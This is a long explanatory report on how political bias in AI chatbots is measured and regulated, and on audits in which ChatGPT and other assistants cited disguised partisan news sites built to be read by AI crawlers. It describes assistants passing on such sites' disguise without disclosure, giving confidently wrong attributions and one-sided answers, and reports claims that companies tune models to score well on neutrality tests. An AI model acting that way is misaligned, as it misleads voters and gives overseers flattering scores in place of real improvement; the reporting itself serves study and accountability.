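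OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes the company's alternative. It builds on "Seeking the Truth Together", a principle in the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI summarizes the principle as keeping ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control". A user can therefore get a one-sided essay by asking for one, but ChatGPT should be objective when nobody has asked for a side.

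OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The topics came from the platforms of the main American parties and from cultural disputes, such as those over parenting. The questions on each topic range from charged liberal to neutral to charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal question mentions "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". The company also wrote reference answers to illustrate its standard of objectivity.

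A model, GPT-5 thinking, then grades the answers. It looks for five kinds of bias, which OpenAI calls axes:

- **User invalidation:** the answer dismisses the user's view in political terms, beyond any disagreement about facts, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** it echoes and amplifies the political stance in the question.
- **Personal political expression:** it presents a political opinion as the model's own.
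- **Asymmetric coverage:** it emphasises one perspective where several legitimate ones exist and the user did not ask for one side.
- **Political refusal:** the model declines a political question without a valid reason under the Model Spec.

Invalidation, escalation and personal expression are faults of voice, while one-sidedness and refusal are faults of coverage. Nothing on the list concerns evidence.

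Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The worst-case scores of two older models, GPT-4o and o3, were 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. All the models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions. They showed moderate bias on charged questions, with more bias on liberal ones than on conservative ones. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias.

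That last figure can mislead because it covers all ChatGPT answers, and most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 500 is political, 0.01 percent of all answers could be as much as 5 percent of the political ones. The scores are also hard to interpret, since even OpenAI's reference answers do not score zero. OpenAI wrote the standard and the reference answers and built the grader, so a blind spot shared by all three would not show up in the results, as with Figdor's test of editorial choices.

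An angry resident might ask ChatGPT why the mayor is poisoning children. By OpenAI's standard, a good answer would answer the question and include the mayor's explanation, without echoing the anger, mocking the word "poisoning" or giving an opinion of the mayor. Hale's two quotations meet all these conditions. Ruiz's article could meet them too, because the rule on invalidation allows disagreement about facts. But the grader would have to know that the laboratory reports had settled whether the water was safe. If it treated the water's safety as a question with several legitimate viewpoints, it could mark her down for covering one of them too briefly.

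OpenAI left web search out of the evaluation, saying that search involves separate systems for retrieval and source selection. This makes the test easier to run and its results easier to trace to the model. But it also leaves the choice of sources untested, so the evaluation would not catch a chatbot that did what the reporter with the three engineers did.

### Asking for both sides of the same argument

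Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests them with pairs of requests from opposite political sides and compares how they handle each. Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* reports that two Claude models scored 95 percent for even-handedness, against 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 percent for Grok 4, 89 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Meta's Llama 4. Because two rivals scored higher, it is harder to suspect Anthropic of designing the test to favor its own models. Anthropic also acknowledged that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

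The pairs make the test practical because the grader does not need to know what a neutral answer would look like, only whether one side got a full essay and the other a brief, half-hearted paragraph. This is a sensible check for the choice between pipes and schools, since a resident on either side should get equal help in making the case. It is less sensible for the question of lead in the water, because a model could get full marks for writing one fluent essay saying the water met the limit and another saying it did not, although the laboratory reports support only the second. The test compares voice and coverage, so a model could pass while inventing facts equally for both sides.

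### A newspaper's test

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test of six models. The *Post* took more than two dozen political questions from a study by Dartmouth and Stanford researchers and asked each model to answer in no more than 30 words, without using the first person. A reporter noted whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. To check that the answers were stable, the *Post* repeated every question five times and had another model sort the results. That model agreed with the reporter in 98 percent of cases.

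OpenAI's model, which The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies as GPT-5.5, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. It endorsed abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and a single government health insurer. The same article reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both perspectives in 93 percent of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave wholly left-leaning answers more often. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, also gave more wholly left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones.

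OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the test's one-sided answers, and OpenAI said it works to "measure and reduce political bias". Anthropic's spokesperson said that Claude usually has more room to give context. This is a fair objection, because a model with a mild lean may mention the other side in a longer answer but leave it out of a 30-word one. But Gemini included both sides within the limit, so the limit cannot fully explain the one-sided answers.

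The *Post* measured only which sides each answer covered. It had removed most differences of voice by banning the first person, and it did not check whether the arguments were sound. When asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, Gemini gave both sides, and no other model offered an argument for conquest. Someone who counts sides will record Gemini's answer as a success, but someone worried about false balance might not.

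### An election in Sweden

The largest of these tests was for the Swedish parliamentary election of September 2026. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that voters often ask chatbots to write something and seldom ask for their opinions. The researchers combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, letters and opinion pieces. Each combination had three versions, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. Six models answered all 24,717 requests in Swedish, producing 148,302 texts. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. The researchers plan to have two people check a sample of 540 labels but have not finished.

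When requests were neutral, OpenAI's model wrote mostly neutral or ambivalent text on 77 of the 107 proposals, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 43 and Grok 4.3 on 9. On 50 proposals, Grok wrote mostly one-sided text in favour. When a request took a side, every model usually took the same side.

None of the models wrote mostly negative text about any proposal, but this may have more to do with the requests than with the models. The researchers' example of a neutral request asks for an essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro. Following it means arguing for the euro, so some of the apparent support probably comes from the models doing what they were asked.

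The researchers then converted the labels to a scale from −2 (wholly against) to +2 (wholly in favour) and averaged them for each proposal. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok's 74 texts included 11 wholly in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against, which gives (22 + 1 − 17 − 40) ÷ 74, or about −0.46. The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok also differed from the other models on migration and crime. For instance, it tended to support making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged close to zero.

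The headline of Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), is easy to misread because an average of zero can come from 77 balanced texts or from texts whose strong, opposing positions cancel out. DeepSeek, one of the five, wrote mostly one-sided support for 38 proposals. Its texts average out to the middle of Swedish politics only because the proposals point in different political directions.

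The comparison with the parties also has a quirk because no party can score zero. Bruinsma and colleagues took the parties' positions from voting-advice websites and coded them as −2, −1, +1 or +2. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text on every issue would be 1 point from a party's mild positions and 2 points from its strong ones, so it would come out closest to whichever party had the fewest strong positions, regardless of that party's politics. The Social Democrats were the nearest party to all six models, but Bruinsma and colleagues say that the differences between parties are too small to show an alignment with any of them. They judged stance, which is a matter of coverage, and did not check the facts in the texts. They also did not study long conversations, in which a chatbot can pick up the user's own views.

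### Approval from both sides

These tests depend on a reporter or a model deciding what counts as balanced. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes asking the people who disagree instead. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, took the idea from Wikipedia, whose editors try to describe a dispute so that all the major participants agree the text presents their views accurately. He argues that an AI system should answer a controversial question in a way that as many people as possible on each side would call a fair account of their view, with the same percentage approving on every side. He calls this *maximum equal approval*.

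Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned this into a formula. Let s₁ and s₂ be the approval that an answer gets from the two sides. An answer is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

neutral answer = the answer on the frontier that minimises |s₁ − s₂|

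They tested the definition on 20 American disputes over values, such as abortion and gun control. For each dispute, they took ten questions from Reddit, some calm and some charged, and generated eight answers to each. More than 7,400 people each stated their position on four of the disputes and rated one answer on each. The table shows average approval for five of the eight kinds of answer, on a scale from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

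| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| GPT 5.4, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| GPT 5.4, told to give one paragraph to each side | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| GPT 5.4, no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.1, no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

If these were five answers to a single question, Grok's would be eliminated first, because both sides prefer the two-paragraph answer. The other four are all on the frontier, and the two-paragraph answer is the neutral one because it has the smallest gap among them. A refusal that annoyed everybody equally would be eliminated for the same reason as Grok's answer. Stray and colleagues made this choice separately for each issue, and the two-paragraph answer was the neutral one on 60 percent of them.

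On average, approval of the balanced two-paragraph answer was only slightly lower, by less than 0.10, than approval of an answer that took the reader's own side. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

This measures coverage as readers perceive it. Participants also rated whether an answer was fair, biased and inclusive, and these ratings tracked approval so closely that they seem to reflect a single attitude. The researchers deliberately chose disputes over values. Stray expects that people who care about accuracy will reject an answer that leaves out important evidence, so equal approval will also tend to reward good evidence. That may be right when both sides know the evidence. But in Ruiz's city, the mayor's supporters have not read the laboratory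 reports, and an answer that mentioned the nine sites might lose more approval among them than it gained among the residents. The answer with maximum equal approval could then be vague about the lead.

Stray rejected objectivity as a goal because a writer can mislead using only true statements, as Marsh did. Kovach and Rosenstiel's rules already forbid that, so the objection is stronger against judging answers only by whether each sentence is true.

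### Why tests rank the same model differently

Taken together, the results look contradictory.

| Test | OpenAI's model | Google's Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: even-handedness on paired requests | 89% (GPT-5) | 97% (2.5 Pro) | 96% (Grok 4) |
| Schaul: which sides appear in 30 words | Left only in 80% (GPT-5.5) | Both in 93% (3.1 Pro) | Left only more often than right only |
| Bruinsma and colleagues: proposals with mostly neutral text, out of 107 | 77 (GPT Chat Latest) | 43 (2.5 Pro) | 9 (Grok 4.3) |
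| Stray and colleagues: gap in approval between liberals and conservatives | 0.12 (GPT 5.4) | 0.07 (3 Flash) | 0.01 (Grok 4.1) |

OpenAI's models rank last of the three in every row except the Swedish one, where GPT is the most neutral by a wide margin. Grok has the smallest gap in approval but the least neutral Swedish texts.

The results differ partly because the tests used different versions of the models, in different languages and at different times. The tests also measured different things. A model that gave wholly left-wing answers to five questions and wholly right-wing answers to five others would have an average lean of zero, so it would look perfectly neutral on a scale like the Swedish one. But it would score zero out of ten, the worst possible result, in a count of answers that include both sides.

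The form of the request also matters. A model that readily writes whatever a user wants will do well on paired requests, because it helps both sides equally. It could do worse on the Swedish test, where the neutral requests often invite an argument in favour. This may partly explain the results for Grok, which complied with requests to support a proposal more often than any other model in that study. Length could explain some of the contrast in GPT's results, since the Swedish texts could be many times longer than 30 words.

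A company can therefore quote whichever test suits it without saying anything false. Stray and colleagues criticise companies' own tests because they measure only American liberal and conservative slant, don't ask people to judge the answers, and don't rigorously define words such as "balance" and "neutral". In the researchers' own data, disputes over the death penalty and labour unions hardly followed the liberal-conservative divide.

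In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that the goal of neutrality is itself a problem. As Bruinsma and colleagues summarise their position, political neutrality has several meanings that can conflict, and removing political judgement from a system completely is impossible and not necessarily desirable. The way companies build chatbots makes this plausible. According to Schaul, companies choose the training text, hire people to score the answers, and write standing instructions, and people with political assumptions make each of those choices. Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should try to approximate neutrality instead.

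Researchers asked ten models about subjects including political opinions, conspiracy theories and universal rights, and had a model decide which approximation of neutrality, if any, each answer used. A refusal, one of the simplest approximations, favours no side in its wording but gives the reader no information. Two people checked 15 outputs from each set of questions. They agreed with the model's decisions more than 85 percent of the time on most sets, but less often on conspiracy theories, universal rights and political opinions that came with a viewpoint attached. Neutrality is harder to recognise in these cases, perhaps because people disagree about whether there are two sides worth presenting. The classification covers an answer's voice and coverage, not whether its claims are well supported.

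### Judges that learn from experts

Of the tests described here, the one from Forum AI, a company that sells evaluations of AI systems, examines evidence most closely. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The company interviews experienced people from fields such as intelligence, journalism and law about their reasoning on particular AI answers, and turns their explanations into written standards. Other experts apply the standards to sample answers, and engineers adjust an AI judge until it reproduces the experts' labels.

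For news, Forum AI judges source quality, factual accuracy and neutrality separately. The source judge sorts each citation into one of six types, from primary documents to informal posts, and marks outlets that a state controls. The neutrality judge first works out what kind of question the user asked, because the right answer depends on it:

- If the user wants an argument for one side, writing it counts as neutral and refusing does not.
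- If the question rests on a false premise, the answer should correct the premise without overcorrecting.
- If the question is about what people should do, the answer should present the positions evenly and not steer the reader.

The standards also penalise an answer that treats a weakly supported claim as equal to a strongly supported one. Hale's article should fail under that rule if the judge knows what is in the laboratory reports. The standards therefore apply to evidence as well as voice and coverage, but sorting a source by type does not show whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

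Goldfarb and colleagues measure agreement between experts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Pairs of experts reached 0.83 on the type of source, 0.72 on neutrality, and 0.65 on which way an answer leaned, just under the company's minimum of 0.67. The AI judge matched the experts' neutrality verdicts with a score of 0.86 out of 1, where both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. Expert guidance made a large difference in judging sources, since a judge that Claude built without it was hardly better than chance at spotting bad ones. But even the guided judge had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts when they ranked whole answers by the quality of their sourcing.

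Forum AI makes a good argument that AI developers cannot credibly grade their own work, though the argument also helps it sell its services. It keeps its test questions secret so that developers cannot train their models on them, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. The experts are also a limited group, and the company concedes that another equally qualified panel might have set different standards. Andrew Hall, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the study that supplied the *Post*'s questions, so the two tests are less independent of each other than they look.

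In May 2026 the company published the results of more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". An answer could fail on any one of the three, and nearly 36 percent contained a factual error. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Grok's biased answers mostly tilted to the right and the others' to the left. In a paper that October, the company said that its method for judging factual accuracy was still at an earlier stage of validation than its methods for bias and source selection, so the figure for errors deserves more caution than the rest.

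### Rules from the US government

The US government requires neutrality in the language models its agencies buy. President Trump set this requirement in July 2025 with Executive Order 14319, directed against what he called "woke" AI. In December the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending and purchasing, issued memorandum M-26-04 to tell agencies how to apply the order. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), sets two separate principles.

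The *truth-seeking* principle requires models to answer truthfully when users want factual information or analysis, to put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It concerns evidence and comes closest to an outcome standard. The *ideological neutrality* principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bans developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into the answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. This second requirement regulates developers' intentions and openness more than the voice or coverage of the answers. A model whose answers favoured one side by accident would not break that ban.

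It makes sense to keep the principles separate, because a true answer can look partisan. If a federal scientist asked a model about the lead in Ruiz's city, a truthful answer would be bad for the mayor. It would still be neutral under the memorandum, because nobody would have built a judgement against the mayor into the model. Officials would find it harder to deal with a question if they considered the accepted evidence itself ideological. Somebody would then have to make a political decision about which principle applied.

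GovExec (2025) reports that agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their internal rules, and that the memorandum prompts them to amend existing contracts. The Department of Energy (2026) told its purchasing staff in May that agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models. According to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*, companies that want federal contracts must measure political bias in their models and disclose it. Their results may depend heavily on the test they choose. Stray and colleagues say that AI companies have responded to the order by tuning their models against neutrality tests, which may improve the models' scores more than their answers.

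The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American law against unfair or deceptive business practices, has proposed a policy that would go beyond government purchasing. In July 2026, its commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on the draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026), says that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to "aim to give truthful and accurate outputs". A company that secretly steered its system towards an ideological goal could therefore be deceiving its customers.

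Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) points out two limits of the proposal. Errors caused by the technology's limitations generally would not count as deception, so an AI system could invent a court case without breaking the rule. A company could also reduce its legal risk with a clear and prominent disclosure. The proposal concerns the developer's purpose and candour, and does not address voice or coverage. Like Kovach and Rosenstiel, the FTC objects more to hidden opinions than to open ones.

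The proposal also challenges state laws. Under Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, AI companies can be liable for discriminatory results when customers use their products. When the FTC (2026) announced the proposal, it said the act appears to coerce companies into altering what their models produce, and suggested that federal law overrides such a rule where the two conflict.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) and two other civil-liberties groups asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that it would violate the constitutional protection of free speech by letting the FTC decide which AI answers are accurate enough, and that its vagueness would let officials informally pressure companies. The FTC could reply that it would punish hidden steering, not inaccuracy. But to prove steering from the answers alone, it would need some idea of what the model would have written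 otherwise, and on a contested question that would come close to deciding which answer was right. Internal company documents would be better evidence of steering.

Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) records that the consultation closed on 31 July and that the agency then began processing the comments. The agency does not appear to have issued a final statement since.

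## Neutral-sounding AI answers built on unchecked sources

Even if an AI company keeps partisan judgements out of its model, its chatbot may give slanted answers when it searches the web, because it takes on the slant of the pages it finds. The FTC's proposal would probably not cover this, since nobody at the company steered the answers. OpenAI's bias test could not detect it because the test excluded web search. In the autumn of 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, and the radio network NPR looked for this kind of slant by examining the sources behind chatbots' answers about the American midterm elections.

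Both tests concerned partisan websites made to look like local newspapers, which journalists call "pink slime". Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes two that covered Alaska's Senate race. American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, a real local outlet, had to tell readers that it was not connected to The Alaska Independent. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* reports that the Navigator's web address was registered in March 2026, but the site has an article dated January, which makes it look more established. One Nation runs at least five more such sites in states with important Senate races. Popular Information traced them through the funding disclosures on their Meta advertisements, which a chatbot's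 user would not see.

### NewsGuard's audit

NewsGuard's analysts published their audit in Politico Magazine on 25 September 2026. They picked six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites of this kind, wrote election prompts based on what those sites had covered, and gave the prompts to seven chatbots. Of the 168 answers, 81 (48.2 percent) cited at least one partisan site. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 13 answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text, although other links sometimes followed.

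The percentages that Novaknown gives for each chatbot correspond to these counts:

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 |
| Copilot | 13 |
| Perplexity | 13 |
| Claude | 12 |
| Gemini | 10 |
| Meta AI | 9 |
| Grok | 7 |

There are too few answers for most of this ranking to mean much. Claude and Gemini are two answers apart, and another round of prompts could easily reverse their order. The ten-answer gap between ChatGPT and Grok is less likely to be due to chance.

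Left-leaning sites appeared in 61 answers and right-leaning ones in 20. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published far more often in the period it examined, so the gap may not reflect political bias in the chatbots. Even an unbiased search system will cite one side more if that side has put more pages online. The two figures add up to exactly 81, so no answer cited sites from both sides.

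The audit counted citations and disclosures, not falsehoods. A partisan site can report a candidate's voting record correctly, and an answer that repeats it will also be correct. The problem is that readers could not take the source's motives into account. According to Kovach and Rosenstiel, editors at the *New York Times* asked whether an anonymous source had an ulterior motive. In 80 of the 81 answers, readers got a publication's name but no indication that they should ask about its motives.

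NewsGuard has a financial interest in these results. NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, would show its ratings next to the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. It has also launched a chatbot that draws only on the roughly 12,000 sites it rates as generally reliable, so it now competes with the products it audits. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and anyone could repeat the test on the same sites, but it is a reason to look closely at the choice of prompts, which made partisan citations more likely than randomly chosen election questions would.

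### The Kalamazoo Beacon

A month later, on 22 and 23 October, NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's search engine, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). One question asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District "care about affordability". ChatGPT listed Sean McCann, a Democrat, first and said he had the "Most detailed published affordability plan". It cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, one of these sites.

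The Beacon presents itself as a local outlet for Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, and its source code labels its pages as news articles. NPR found 16 stories on the site, all about McCann. It is one of ten such sites, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive House race. Each candidate also has a second site of opinion articles urging people to vote for them. VisionHeight, a digital security firm, placed the ten in a larger group of 37 sites that mostly promote Democrats. Registration data show that all 37 were set up on 15 September, and 36 of them were registered within eight minutes.

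NPR could not find out who was behind the sites. The Democratic Party's committee for House campaigns denied involvement. JoAnna Mendoza, an Arizona candidate whom the sites promoted, said she was not behind them and did not know who was. McCann did not respond. The evidence points to a single operator but does not connect that operator to any campaign.

The operator built the sites for chatbots to read. The sites explicitly allow a long list of AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, and many of their articles are written as questions and answers. Each site also has an llms.txt file, which most websites lack, listing its articles in plain text. Anchor Change's *Voters Are Using AI to Fact Check* points out that several major news organisations have blocked AI companies' crawlers in disputes over payment and copyright. The Beacon may therefore be easier for a chatbot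 to read than a newspaper with reporters in the district. This advantage is probably greatest in small races that few real outlets cover. For five Michigan city council candidates, ChatGPT cited the Wolverine State Report, one of the network's sites, every time.

ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its 37 answers. Gemini never did, although it declined to answer seven of the questions. The sites were also missing from the first page of Google's search results and from the AI summaries above them. Earlier in October, at least one of the sites had appeared on Google's first page, above the election reference site Ballotpedia. Google told NPR that it had detected a policy violation and taken "swift action", and its AI features rely on its search rankings. A spam filter may therefore have excluded the sites before Gemini could process them, so the result does not show that Google's models evaluate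 sources better than OpenAI's. In NewsGuard's audit, which used different sites, Gemini cited partisan ones in 10 of 24 answers.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's search draws on varied sources to let users "make their own judgements". This leaves the checking to the reader, as journalism of assertion does. The company also said it acts when people report problems. After receiving the reply, NPR asked ChatGPT a question five more times, and it cited the Beacon every time. If ChatGPT cited the site only half the time, five citations in a row would have about a 3 percent chance. ChatGPT called McCann's plan the most detailed in only some of the five answers.

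Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns to tailor their messages to chatbots, but that posing as a news outlet crosses into deception. Most of the network's sites, however, are openly partisan and link to sources such as congressional voting records. People who read several Beacon stories would probably work out the site's purpose, but those who read only ChatGPT's answer would see a name that sounds like a newspaper's.

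### The Michigan answer under two tests

McCann was running to unseat Bill Huizenga, the sitting Republican congressman, according to *Sean McCann's plan to stop lawmakers from getting rich in office* (Kaminski, 2026). Shafina Barnett was running for the Green Party. Suppose ChatGPT's full answer described all three candidates in the same calm tone, listed McCann first, and included the phrase about his plan and the link to the Beacon.

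The answer would do well on a neutrality test. On OpenAI's five axes, it does not dismiss the user's view, amplify a political stance, offer a political opinion of its own or refuse. It might lose points only for one-sided coverage, because McCann comes first and is the only candidate to get a superlative. A strict grader would mark the answer down for this, while a lenient one would accept "most detailed" as a description. The chatbot could fix this by listing the candidates alphabetically, giving each two sentences and dropping the superlative. The answer would then pass, but it could still rely on the Beacon.

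Giving every candidate equal space could even add a second disguised message. Spidel (2026), in *Green Party officials criticize a conservative-backed flyer promoting a Green Party candidate*, reported that flyers praising Barnett were circulating around Kalamazoo, paid for by Progressive Champions PAC, which got all of its money from a Republican-aligned group. Green Party officials said the aim was to draw votes away from Democrats. If a chatbot filled Barnett's two sentences with similar material from the web, its answer would look more balanced but be less trustworthy.

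Kovach and Rosenstiel's five rules raise different objections to the same answer.

| Rule | How it applies to the answer | What it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Never add anything that was not there | "Most detailed" compares McCann's plan with the other candidates' plans | The comparison, unless the system read all of them |
| Never deceive the audience | The link looks like a citation of a local newspaper | The unexplained name, which passes on the site's disguise |
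| Be transparent about methods and motives | Readers need to know who is speaking and why | The missing facts that all 16 of the site's stories are about McCann and that nobody knows who runs it |
| Rely on original reporting | The candidates' own plans and voting records are better evidence | The use of a promotional site in their place |
| Exercise humility | A published plan does not show what a candidate cares about, and the superlative came and went when NPR repeated its question | The confident wording |

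Under these rules, the chatbot would have to open each candidate's own material, say which documents it had compared, and either leave out the Beacon or explain what it is. McCann could still come first. If the comparison showed that his plan was the most detailed, the chatbot should say so, even though Huizenga's supporters might dislike it. Unlike a neutrality test, which would rule out any ranking, these rules exclude only rankings that nobody checked.

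A little checking would have raised suspicion about the Beacon. Its llms.txt file, which presumably exists to help chatbots use the site, lists its articles, and every one is about the same man. A system that read the list before citing the site would have had the main fact that NPR's reporters found. Identifying the site's operator would have been harder, since NPR could not do it even with a security firm's research.

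### Poor sourcing beyond elections

Disguised partisan sites are an unusual hazard, but more ordinary sourcing faults are widespread in answers about the news. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and other members to test ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged the answers, in 14 languages. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* gives the main results:

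- 45 percent of answers had at least one significant problem.
- 31 percent had serious problems with sourcing, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions.
- 20 percent had major problems with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information.

Since only 20 percent of answers had major accuracy problems, at least 11 percent of all answers must have been badly sourced without being badly inaccurate. Those answers would have passed a test of accuracy alone, but readers would have had trouble checking them.

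In 2025, Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, more than double the rate of the other assistants, largely because of its sourcing. Google has since replaced its models. The EBU and BBC study followed an earlier one by the BBC alone. The broadcasters warn that the two sets of results are not directly comparable, but they did find some improvement. They also have a stake in the findings, since assistants use their reporting and may draw away their audiences.

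The EBU and BBC also published a toolkit that classifies the faults, which include inventing sources or links, making sourcing claims that nobody can verify, and crediting the wrong outlet when several have carried the same syndicated story. The last error matters because an answer citing three outlets may appear to have three confirmations when all of them reprinted one agency's report. Newspapers have long had the same problem, as Barbara Baerns found when she traced uncorrected agency errors into the German press.

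Earlier research had shown that AI search tools were bad at even the simplest part of citation, identifying where a text came from. In November 2024, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave ChatGPT's search tool 200 quotations from news articles and asked for the source of each. It was partly or entirely wrong about 153 and indicated uncertainty in only seven answers. Their *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) extended the test to eight tools and 1,600 queries, using excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results. Together the tools got more than 60 percent wrong, with error rates ranging from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3. These tools are now several generations out of date, but it is still relevant that most of their wrong answers sounded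 as confident as the right ones.

Tow's researchers tested whether a tool could find the source of a text it already had. Most users instead need to know whether a cited page supports the answer. A tool could get a perfect score on the Tow test and still cite the Beacon, because the sentence about McCann's plan did come from there.

An answer can also accurately cite a real news organisation and still be poorly sourced. Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* was written days after American and Israeli aircraft struck Iran. In it, the political economist Andrew Hall, who advises the company, says that the leading models mostly gave balanced answers about the war. But when Forum AI asked ChatGPT "Why did the US and Israel bomb Iran?", the entire answer relied on reporting by Al Jazeera, which Qatar's government funds. Hall reports a single run and does not reproduce the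 answer, which may have been fair and correct. It still fails one test on Kovach and Rosenstiel's checklist, that controversial facts have more than one source. The governments' motives were among the most disputed facts of the war, and a system that read only one outlet could not have discovered whether others contradicted it.

Hall also describes the opposite fault in some answers, which put so much emphasis on presenting every side that they risked leaving the user with no clear idea of what was happening. Both faults can come from not checking sources, because a system that has not weighed its sources can only repeat one of them or list them all.

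Forum AI's larger study of news questions suggests that AI answers commonly rely on government outlets. About 15 percent of all the answers cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet, according to Anchor Change, and among answers on foreign policy the figure was 35 percent, according to The Star. Some of these citations may be appropriate, because a state outlet can be the right source for its government's official position, though not for whether that position is true.

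### How common these failures are in ordinary use

None of these audits measured how often ordinary users get such answers. NewsGuard based its questions on the coverage of twelve partisan sites, so its 48.2 percent applies only to questions about topics those sites had covered. If one election question in five is about such a topic, and chatbots behave as they did in the audit, about one election answer in ten would cite a partisan site. If only one question in a hundred is, about one answer in 200 would. Nobody outside the AI companies knows which estimate is closer. NPR likewise concentrated on races where it knew the network was active, and it asked each question only once, although a chatbot can give quite different answers to the same question.

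The broadcasters' study is closer to ordinary use because its questions covered the news in general rather than being built around suspect sites. But journalists' test questions are not a sample of the questions people type, which may be vaguer, more personal or more loaded.

The audits also provide little evidence about harm, because neither NewsGuard nor NPR tested whether anyone believed the answers or voted differently. Novaknown cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 13 percent of American adults said they used chatbots to get news. In a Pew survey the year before, only 24 percent of people who got news this way thought it was easy to tell what was true, and about half said they at least sometimes came across chatbot news they believed was inaccurate. People who are already doubtful may discount weak answers, or they may doubt good ones too.

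The evidence on whether chatbots do worse than search engines is partly in the chatbots' favour, though NewsGuard's older audits looked bad. Lawfare recounts one from July 2024 in which ten leading models repeated the claims of a Russian influence operation 31.75 percent of the time, failing to recognise that sites such as the "Boston Times" were propaganda. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that the share of false claims in a broader NewsGuard test rose from 18 percent in August 2024 to 35 percent a year later. But NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reports a test by NPR and NewsGuard in which chatbots failed less often than search engines.

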